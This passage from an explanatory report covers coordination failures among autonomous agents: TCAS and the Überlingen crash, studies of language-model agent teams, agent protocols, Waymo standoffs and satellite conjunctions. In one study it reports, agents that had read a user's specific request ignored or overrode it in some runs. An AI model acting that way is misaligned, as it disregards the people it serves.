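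Switching off the replies solves the problem. If Alice sends one message and Bob cannot reply, choosing B earns her 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7 on average, and Bob can safely choose B when he receives the message.

The result also depends on the players' losses being separate. In Rubinstein's game, A is safe for Alice even if Bob has chosen B and loses 20. If they shared that loss, A would no longer be safe, and choosing B after enough messages could again be an equilibrium. In a common-interest game, the best joint plan is always an equilibrium, because neither agent can raise the shared payoff by deviating from it. The electronic mail game therefore matters more for agents with different owners than for teammates that share a payoff.

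### How two aircraft choose different directions

Aviation has a fixed rule for aircraft with no shared history that must take different roles within seconds. Most large airliners carry TCAS II, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of air traffic control. Each unit repeatedly queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates how soon they could collide. When the estimate falls below a threshold, between 15 and 35 seconds depending on altitude, the unit must direct its pilots to climb or descend.

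If both aircraft carry TCAS II, the two units settle the directions as follows:

- Before choosing, a unit checks whether the other has already sent its choice. If it has, the unit takes the opposite direction.
- If no choice has arrived, the unit picks the direction that should give the most vertical separation. It then sends the other unit a restriction, such as an instruction not to pass above, and repeats it every second.
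- If both units pick the same direction at the same moment, the one with the higher transponder address reverses its choice.

Every transponder has a unique address, so the last rule always selects exactly one aircraft. The identical Follow-the-Leader agents that scored 0 points together had no such difference between them. The address is unrelated to which aircraft is better placed to climb, but it is enough to break the symmetry. The units also don't need common knowledge. They repeat a short message whose meaning is fixed by the standard, which leaves a small chance that every copy fails.

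On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were converging at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the TCAS units called for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

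The two TCAS units had coordinated opposite directions, as designed. If both crews had followed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed and the other descended. If both had followed only the controller, one would have descended and the other stayed level. The danger arose because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. German investigators found that the international and airline instructions on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the International Civil Aviation Organization later clarified that pilots should follow TCAS even when a controller tells them otherwise. Fixed rules can replace experience only if the agents also know which rule takes priority when rules conflict.

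### Language-model agents that can send messages

Language-model agents have a rich language and often a channel for sending each other messages. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested how much these help agents coordinate, using 77 scenarios and up to five recent models. In each scenario, several simulated users wanted something from one limited resource. The study compared a single agent that served every user (a coordinator) with teams in which each user had a separate agent. Agents could exchange messages in only some of the teams.

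In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers had jobs to run on a shared overnight budget that was too small to run every job. In a second, four programmers wanted their fixes merged into shared software before a deadline. In a third, patients needed urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. The table gives average results as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

| Environment | Opus 5, team with messages | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team with messages | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
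|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget | 30 | 64 | 12 | 32 |
| Software deadline | 81 | 92 | 78 | 93 |
| Clinic | 71 | 84 | 65 | 74 |

These are not common-interest games, since the users want different things and the agents have no built-in shared goal. But the coordinator faced the same competing requests, so scarcity alone cannot explain why the teams did worse. Either the agents failed to coordinate their actions, or each gave too much weight to its own user. The averages are consistent with both explanations, but some of the detailed results are easier to explain as miscoordination.

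Messages did help with the shared budget, where silent teams reached only 7% and 2% of the best outcome. But as teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%, or fewer than two of the 16. Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own raised scores at every team size. When the researchers also told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams serving 4 or 8 users beat the coordinator. The researchers think no agent in the leaderless teams took responsibility for setting priorities.

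In a fourth environment, agents often acted before messages sent to them had reached their models. Groups of users shared a food order or a travel booking, and one user in each group made a specific request, such as having only a side dish. The agent that placed the order had been sent this request in 94–99% of completed team runs. However, in only 47–67% of those runs was the request in its model's input when it placed the order, because the software delivered messages between the agent's turns. The final order met the request in 56–68% of runs where it was in the input, compared with 19–36% where it was not.

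Paliskara and colleagues then reran the failed cases with a check that blocked an order until the agent had read all its messages. With the check, 73% of the reruns succeeded for Opus 5 and 62% for Sonnet 5. Without it, 46% and 30% succeeded, so the check added about 28 and 32 percentage points. Letting only a lead agent place the order did no better than a plain rerun. Even agents that had read the request ignored or overrode it in at least three runs out of ten.

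In the clinic, silent teams mostly matched or beat teams with messages. Silent Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81% of cases, compared with about 70% for those with messages. Silent agents could still read shared notes about each patient, which may have given them most of the information they needed. Missing information was not the main problem for Opus 5. In 80% of the cases where its teams failed to book an urgent patient whose details had arrived over several calls, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end. Instructions to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from any caller and book before ending the call raised the Opus 5 teams' success to 95%. Much of the clinic gap therefore came from how the agents used their information, and only part of it from coordination.

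*Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) reports similar trouble in a task where interests are closer. Agents for a professor, students and teaching assistants had to arrange meetings by direct messages. All were honest, but success generally fell as the number of participants grew. One tested set-up failed whenever it had to find a time for more than one assistant. The agents either kept exchanging messages without settling on a time or gave different assistants different times for the same meeting. They shared a language and could message each other in pairs, but they had nothing that the whole group could see. By default, when the professor's agent replied to one assistant, it had no access to its conversations with the others, so it could not combine their answers.

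### Agreement from visible choices

Agents that can all see each other's current choices may reach agreement without messages or memory. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) gave each agent in a group one of two meaningless labels, split evenly at the start. At each step, the program picked one agent at random, showed it everyone else's current label and asked which label it wanted to support. The agents did not remember earlier steps, and the prompt did not tell them to agree or reward them for agreeing.

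Let m be the share of the group supporting the first label minus the share supporting the second. For nearly all the models, the probability of choosing the first label was close to

P(m) = ½(1 + tanh(βm)),

where β measures how strongly a model follows the majority. At β = 0, the agent tosses a coin. At β = 2, it joins a 60–40 majority about 69% of the time. If β is 1 or less, no lasting majority forms. The reason is the same as in high-entropy training, where a similar equation shows that no arbitrary code can survive if the agents' choices are random enough.

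Larger groups need a larger β to reach full agreement. Even when everyone else supports the same label, an agent still picks the other one with a probability of about e^(−2β). A group of N agents therefore makes about N × e^(−2β) stray choices per full round of updates, which equals one when β = ½ ln N. De Marzo and colleagues find the same threshold by a more careful analysis. It is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. The time needed for complete agreement grows exponentially with group size when β is below the threshold, but only logarithmically when β is above it, so even a very large group can then agree quickly.

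Most models also followed the majority less closely in larger groups. Llama 3 70B could reach agreement in groups of up to about 30, GPT-4o up to about 80 and GPT-4 Turbo up to about 1,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size tested. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the limits are weak evidence about current systems. The study has since appeared in *Science Advances*. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that it shows "a basic ingredient is in place", not that agents can already cooperate on complex tasks.

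The experiment made agreement easier in two ways. Only one agent changed its choice at a time, so two agents could not keep swapping sides as Alice and Bob did when each copied the other. The agents also had many chances to change before anything depended on the result. At a first meeting where the first action counts, agents have no current choices to observe. Following the majority also fails when agents need different roles, as at a narrow bridge.

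Meaningful labels could also skew the models' choices. When the options were "yes" and "no", models favoured "yes" so strongly that the formula no longer fitted. Such a bias would help a group that only needs to agree, because it gives everyone the same focal point, but it would be harmful if "no" were the right answer.

### Protocols for format and meaning

Developers have begun to standardize how agents from different companies exchange messages. In 2025 Google released Agent2Agent, a protocol under which an agent publishes a description of its skills and other agents send it tasks. The protocol defines the structure of messages and the stages of a task, such as "working", "completed" or "input required". An older standard, Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, standardizes how a model connects to its tools.

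Both protocols define some meanings. For example, an agent that receives "completed" knows that its partner has stopped working on the task. But the protocols leave the content of a task mostly to ordinary language or to data fields that developers define themselves. If one agent sends the position (1,2) in a valid message, the other may still read the row as the column. Developers can prevent this particular mistake by naming the fields "row" and "column". Agent2Agent also allows extensions with more specific rules, but those help only if both agents support the same one.

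Earlier protocols tried to specify more of a message's meaning. In the late 1990s, the standards body FIPA defined message types such as "inform", "request" and "propose" by what the sender believes and intends, and gave each message a field naming the vocabulary it used. This made the purpose of a message much clearer, but agents still had to know the same vocabulary beforehand, and a receiver could not check whether the sender really had the beliefs that the definition required. Language models can now fill many of these gaps by interpreting ordinary sentences, although they occasionally interpret the same sentence differently.

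The agents in the shared-budget scenarios worked through a tool built on the Model Context Protocol and could message each other freely, yet their teams achieved less than half as much as the coordinator. The protocol determined how to submit or cancel a job, but not whose job should go first. TCAS II settles the equivalent question for aircraft because its designers knew in advance that the only choice was between climbing and descending. A general protocol for agents cannot list every such choice, but it could specify which agent proposes a plan and which gives way when two proposals conflict.

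## Which settings are most exposed

A rule about who gives way protects only the agents that use it, and only in situations its designers foresaw. How exposed agents are without such a rule depends on the setting. Settings are easier to compare if we separate the conditions that make miscoordination possible from those that only make it more frequent or more harmful.

### Necessary conditions and aggravating ones

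Agents miscoordinate for lack of experience only if two things are true at once:

- several good solutions exist, and they fail when mixed;
- nothing tells the agents which solution to use before they act.

Suppose that a fraction s of meetings offers several incompatible solutions, and that in a fraction u of those meetings nothing settles the choice in time. If the agents then clash with probability m, and each clash costs L, the expected loss per meeting is

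s × u × m × L.

With s = 1%, u = 10% and m = 50%, agents clash once in 2,000 meetings. If either s or u is zero, they never clash for this reason, however high L is.

A shared convention, a record of past dealings, a message or a visible signal can each settle the choice, so u is high only where all four are missing. Several conditions make this more likely, but no single one is necessary.

Settings that mix agents from different developers are among the most exposed, because those agents are less likely to share a convention. Agents from the same developer can also clash when they need different roles.

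A record of past interactions is less useful when partners change often. If an agent needs about k informative meetings to learn how a partner behaves, and the partner changes after n meetings, the agent spends roughly k/n of its meetings without that knowledge. With k = 4, the share is 80% if partners change every 5 meetings and 1% if they change every 400. The problem is worse for rare situations, because even a long record may contain few examples of them. An agent that cannot recognise its partner, or that keeps no memory, is in the same position as one whose partner changes every meeting.

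Agents that lack time cannot fix miscoordination by exchanging messages. A car at 50 km/h covers about 28 metres in two seconds, so a two-second exchange may end too late to help. Agents can also fail to coordinate when they have plenty of time, as the two copies of Grok 3 did when they read the same maze coordinates in opposite orders.

The harm from a first mistake affects L, but severe harm cannot make an otherwise impossible clash possible. An irreversible mistake also prevents the agents from trying again and using what they learned.

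### Opposite rules on the same road

Hammond and colleagues tested what happens when two cars follow opposite rules for yielding to an emergency vehicle. They fine-tuned two versions of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, training each further on a narrow set of examples. One version learned to yield to the right, which the researchers gave as the US rule, and the other learned to yield to the left, which they gave as the Indian rule.

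In each simulation, an ambulance approached two cars from behind on a two-lane road. GPT-4 Vision described the scene in words, and the model driving each car then chose an action, such as moving to the right lane. A simulation counted as a failure if the two cars' actions conflicted and blocked the ambulance. The fine-tuned pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), and a pair of ordinary GPT-3.5 models failed in 2 of 40 (5%).

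The difference is far too large to be chance, but the researchers picked two incompatible rules and gave one to each car, so the result doesn't show how often separately developed cars would acquire opposite rules. Hammond and colleagues also describe no control test with two models tuned to the same rule, so the fine-tuning itself may have caused some of the failures. The models are now several generations old, and the researchers caution that the set-up leaves out complex sensors and continuous control. The experiment does show that two agents that each follow a sensible rule can block an ambulance if they can't discover the conflict first.

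Real cars are unlikely to meet this conflict, because national law gives every car in a country the same rule. Gaps and contradictions in the law are more likely to cause trouble. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Waymo's Chris Ludwick gives the example of a car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck. The car is not supposed to cross a double yellow line, but it is not supposed to obstruct traffic either. Two cars that meet at such a truck from opposite directions have no clear rule about which should go first.

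### Standoffs between cars from one company

Jakob Foerster, who worked on the study by Hayler and colleagues, posted the July 2024 video of two Waymo cars hesitating at a narrow passage. The team later modelled the Narrow Tunnel game on it. Both cars ran the same software, which could not break the tie unless it used something that differed between them, such as an identification number (as TCAS does) or a random choice.

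Similar incidents have followed. California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* describes a video from 15 November 2024 that closely matches Ludwick's example. Two Waymo cars were stuck behind an Amazon van. A third had stopped while apparently trying to pass the van from the opposite direction, and a fourth was waiting behind the third.

The best-documented standoff, on a dead-end street in San Francisco on 6 December 2025, was only partly a case of mutual yielding. According to KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*, Waymo said that two of its cars had made "minor contact at low speed" during a multi-point turn. ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) reports that a third car, coming the other way, apparently stopped when it sensed them. The three cars blocked residents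 from driving out until someone came to resolve the standoff. Ahmed Banafa, an AI expert, told California Insider that each vehicle acts independently to stay safe, which can cause confusion when they face each other in a tight space.

Two other videos look more like the one from 2024, but the evidence for them is thinner. Miami New Times describes a 21-second clip of two Waymo cars sitting motionless at an intersection in Miami Beach while traffic built up behind them. *Two Waymo Robotaxis Get Stuck Head-to-Head on San Francisco Side Street*, from the minor outlet DM News, describes two cars that met head-on in a street with room for only one. Both hesitated and repeatedly tried to edge past each other before they got through.

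A handful of videos cannot show exactly how common standoffs are. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo had more than 2,000 cars and had recently completed 100 million autonomous miles. So few videos from that much driving suggest that long standoffs are rare, although people probably film only some of them. The recorded consequences were delays and one light bump.

None of these incidents involved cars from two companies. Encounters between different companies' cars are likely to become more common, because Zoox planned to start charging for rides in 2026 in San Francisco, where Waymo already ran hundreds of cars. If 800 Waymo cars shared the streets with 100 from Zoox, there would be 80,000 possible pairs of one Waymo and one Zoox car, and most pairs would seldom meet. But the cars would run only two software systems, so each fleet could quickly learn how the other normally drives if each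 company pooled its cars' records and the cars could recognise the other company's vehicles.

Those records would go out of date whenever a company changed its software. Ludwick told The Wall Street Journal that cars become disruptive when they are too passive, and the article describes Waymo's cars as having become more assertive. A car that had learned to expect a Waymo to wait would then be relying on outdated information. If two companies responded to a series of standoffs by making their cars more assertive at the same time, cars that used to wait for each other might start to advance together.

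### A safe fallback that every car uses at once

In December 2025, a substation fire in San Francisco cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses. Traffic lights went dark, which put many cars in a rare situation at the same time. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped before crossing, while others stopped in the middle of intersections, where drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo paused its service.

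Waymo said its cars could treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes asked remote staff to confirm the decision first. In Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026), Waymo attorney Allison Drutchas explains that these requests quickly overwhelmed the staff when a whole section of a city lost power.

Stopping to ask is a safe fallback for one car on an ordinary day. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 5. If a blackout raises the number to 50, the queue grows by 30 a minute. After ten minutes, a car that asks for help waits 15 minutes for an answer and may block other cars the whole time. Waymo concluded that a car needs to recognise when this extra caution no longer makes sense and proceed without an answer.

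This was mainly a shortage of capacity, but miscoordination may have prolonged it. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free certain cars first. That is hard if the company treats each car as independent. The blackout also shows why s and u can rise together. It created unfamiliar situations all over the city and disabled the traffic lights, which normally set the right of way.

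### Satellites that may both move

Two satellites on course for a collision face a problem much like that of two aircraft. Suppose each can raise its orbit, lower it or leave it unchanged. They are safe if they move in different directions or if only one moves, but they are still in danger if both move the same way by the same amount. If each operator chooses up or down at random, both choose the same direction half the time.

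The best-known incident involved Aeolus, a wind-measuring satellite of the European Space Agency (ESA), and one of SpaceX's Starlink satellites. On 28 August 2019, when the estimated chance of a collision was about 1 in 50,000, the two operators agreed by email that neither satellite needed to move. Later estimates from the US Air Force raised the chance to about 1 in 600, above the usual threshold of 1 in 10,000. SpaceX said that a fault in its on-call paging system kept its operator from seeing the messages about the change. ESA moved Aeolus on 2 September, and the satellites passed each other safely.

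The operators had days to talk and working email addresses for each other, but a message went unread. ESA could act alone because it had reason to think the other satellite would stay on course. If SpaceX had seen the new estimate but not ESA's plan, it might have moved its own satellite too, and the two manoeuvres could have cancelled each other out. Only ESA moved its satellite, so the incident is evidence of a weak communication channel rather than of incompatible manoeuvres.

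Starlink satellites can also avoid collisions automatically, which makes it more important for other operators to know what they will do. When a OneWeb satellite approached a Starlink satellite in 2021, OneWeb said that SpaceX switched off the automatic system so that only OneWeb's satellite would move. (SpaceX disputed OneWeb's description of the event as a near miss.) In the same year, NASA and SpaceX agreed that Starlink satellites would move out of the way of NASA's spacecraft, and that NASA would not move its own unless SpaceX told it otherwise.

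The NASA agreement breaks the symmetry in advance, so it does not depend on a message arriving before each encounter. But it covers only two operators. If each pair among 20 operators made a separate agreement, they would need 190 agreements, which might differ. One common rule would serve the same purpose, provided every operator knew about it and could tell which satellite had to move.

### Rescue robots from several organisations

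After an earthquake, a fire service, an army unit and a charity might each send drones to search the same area. They would want the same outcome, but their drones might never have worked together. Documented clashes between autonomous rescue robots from different organisations are hard to find, so the risk is plausible but not established. The closest real events involve human pilots. In January 2025, a privately flown drone hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles and put it out of service. The collision shows that an uncoordinated aircraft can disrupt an emergency response, although the drone's pilot was not part of that response.

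A simple calculation shows how much searchers could lose without any collision. Suppose that ten drones divide ten sectors among themselves, and that each has time to search one. If each picks a sector at random, the expected number of sectors that nobody searches is

10 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 3.5.

If all ten drones instead follow the same reasonable rule, such as searching the sector with the most damaged buildings first, they will leave nine sectors unsearched. Reasoning alike makes the result worse because the task requires the drones to take different roles.

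Drones that can see each other could spread out once they detect the overlap, or an incident commander could assign the sectors. The danger is greatest if the disaster that brings unfamiliar drones together has also knocked out the communications network, the easiest way to coordinate them. The drones could search the missed sectors later, but a trapped person might not survive the delay.

### Software agents that meet once

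Software agents can encounter far more unfamiliar agents than robots can. An assistant arranging a sale or a meeting for its user may deal with another user's assistant only once, and either may start its next task with no memory of the last. Hayler and colleagues point to software such as Cursor, where programmers have agents built on different companies' models write code together. These agents' first encounter is only partly one between strangers, since they usually work for one person and can read the same files.

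These agents normally have time to exchange messages, and they can often undo a mistake. Their main difficulty is noticing a misunderstanding before they act on it. Suppose one assistant writes dates as day/month and the other reads them as month/day. For 221 days of the year, such as 25/3, the second assistant would see an impossible month and could notice the error. On 12 days, such as 4/4, the two readings agree. On the other 132 days, or 36% of the year, the second assistant would get a valid but wrong date. The two might then confirm a meeting for different days without either noticing.

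The same meeting place may also look different to each agent. Hayler and colleagues give the example of agents that read one website in two languages. In their experiments, translating the Cat and Dog game into German left the payoffs unchanged but altered how some models behaved. Qwen3-14B, for instance, bailed out more often when it played Alice. An English-language agent that expected the usual behaviour would have been wrong about its partner and unable to see why.

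So far, the evidence for such failures comes from laboratory tests, not records of agents in ordinary use. Most failures would only waste a booking or duplicate some work. Failures could do more harm when they lead to actions that agents cannot undo, such as sending a payment, deleting a file or publishing private information. An agent could reduce this risk by restating its understanding in a different form before such an action, for example by writing "3 April" instead of "3/4".

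### Comparing the settings

All the settings in the table sometimes offer several incompatible solutions, so the table compares only the other conditions. The last two rows describe less exposed settings. The entries are judgements based on the cases and calculations above.

| Setting | Partner's origin and turnover | Time to exchange messages | First mistake | Useful history | Evidence of clashes |
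|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars from different companies | independent, with frequent updates | often too little | a delay or a crash | possible if companies pool records | simulation only |
| Cars from one company that decide separately | same software | often enough | usually a delay | available | several videos |
| Satellites of different operators | independent, but few and known | usually days | irreversible | available | a missed message, but no collision |
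| Rescue robots from different organisations | independent, new at each disaster | uncertain | lost time, possibly lives | little | plausible risk |
| Software agents that meet once | independent, often changing | usually plenty | mostly reversible | none | laboratory tests |
| Centrally directed fleet | one controller | little need for messages | depends on the task | available | faults that hit the whole fleet |
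| Long-term partners with records | independent but stable | varies | often already behind them | good for common situations | mainly a risk in rare situations |

Rescue robots face the most conditions that make miscoordination worse, although nobody seems to have recorded a clash between them. Self-driving cars from different companies are almost as exposed in an emergency, when they may have neither time to communicate nor a relevant record of past interactions. They are much safer on an ordinary street, because traffic law settles most choices and a stopped car can usually try again. Software agents have no record of past interactions at all, but in most tasks they are protected because they have time and can undo their actions.

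A fleet with one owner can still miscoordinate if each vehicle decides for itself, as Waymo's cars apparently did when they got stuck. A controller that saw both cars could tell one of them to reverse.

Under central direction, however, one fault can stop every vehicle. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a glitch hit more than a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis at once on 31 March 2026. A fleet can limit this risk by giving each car a local rule to follow when it loses contact with the controller. But that rule must also determine which of two cars goes first at a narrow street, or the original problem returns during the outage.

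### Whether better AI removes the problem

Hammond and colleagues expect near-term risks of miscoordination in settings where agents cannot rely on messages. They also note that agents need to recognise when they have something to coordinate, which may not be obvious in a new situation. They expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. They argue that advances in language models leave fewer settings where agents fail because they cannot communicate. Many systems also derive from the same underlying model, which may make it easier for them to predict each other.

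Some recent results support this expectation. Hayler and colleagues cite a study of language models in full Hanabi, in which stronger models scored higher when playing with each other. The best agents averaged about 15 points, compared with more than 20 for experienced people and more than 24 for agents trained to play with unfamiliar partners. The models' scores were also inflated, because a program worked out some of the logical deductions for them and teams kept their points after losing all their lives. In Hayler and colleagues' own experiments, which used a small version of Hanabi, smaller models also did worse than larger ones.

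Current models can also get past a toy version of the kind of deadlock that stopped the Waymo cars. In Narrow Tunnel, Grok 4.1 Fast chose its moves turn by turn against a copy of itself and never failed in 50 games, where failure means a score of −20 or worse. GPT-5.2 failed in about 2% of its games. However, programs that different models wrote in advance failed in 17% of games, and separate programs by the same model failed in 20%. An agent that reconsiders after each blocked move can escape a deadlock that a fixed program repeats, so how developers use a model may matter as much as how capable it is.

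Other results suggest that general ability is not enough for agents to coordinate. In Cat and Dog, Qwen3-14B, which has about 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), chose the safe fallback, while Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which has about a trillion, did not. Newer models and more reasoning effort did not consistently improve results, and exchanging messages was not enough to close the gap between teams of agents and a single coordinator in the tests by Paliskara and colleagues.

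Time pressure may also make agents less able to avoid miscoordination. Hayler and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, the two models that had behaved best in Cat and Dog, and both made markedly worse choices. The researchers did this to measure the models' action probabilities, not to imitate an emergency. Still, an agent that needs several seconds of reasoning to recognise an ambiguous signal might not have time to do so in traffic. Faster models would help, but their partners may also come to act faster.

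More basically, no amount of ability can supply information that does not exist. Even a perfect reasoner who meets a stranger in Cat and Dog can do no better than the safe fallback, and without a fallback, two such reasoners would misread each other half the time. Better reasoning can lower m where a safe fallback exists and u where the agents have overlooked a cue or a chance to talk, but it does much less where they have no fallback, cue or chance to talk.

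The total number of clashes also depends on how often agents meet. If better models cut the failure rate per meeting to a tenth, but companies deploy enough agents that unfamiliar ones meet a hundred times as often, there will be ten times as many clashes. The studies so far measure failure rates in games the researchers chose, and the robotaxi videos record single events, so neither shows whether the total is rising or falling.
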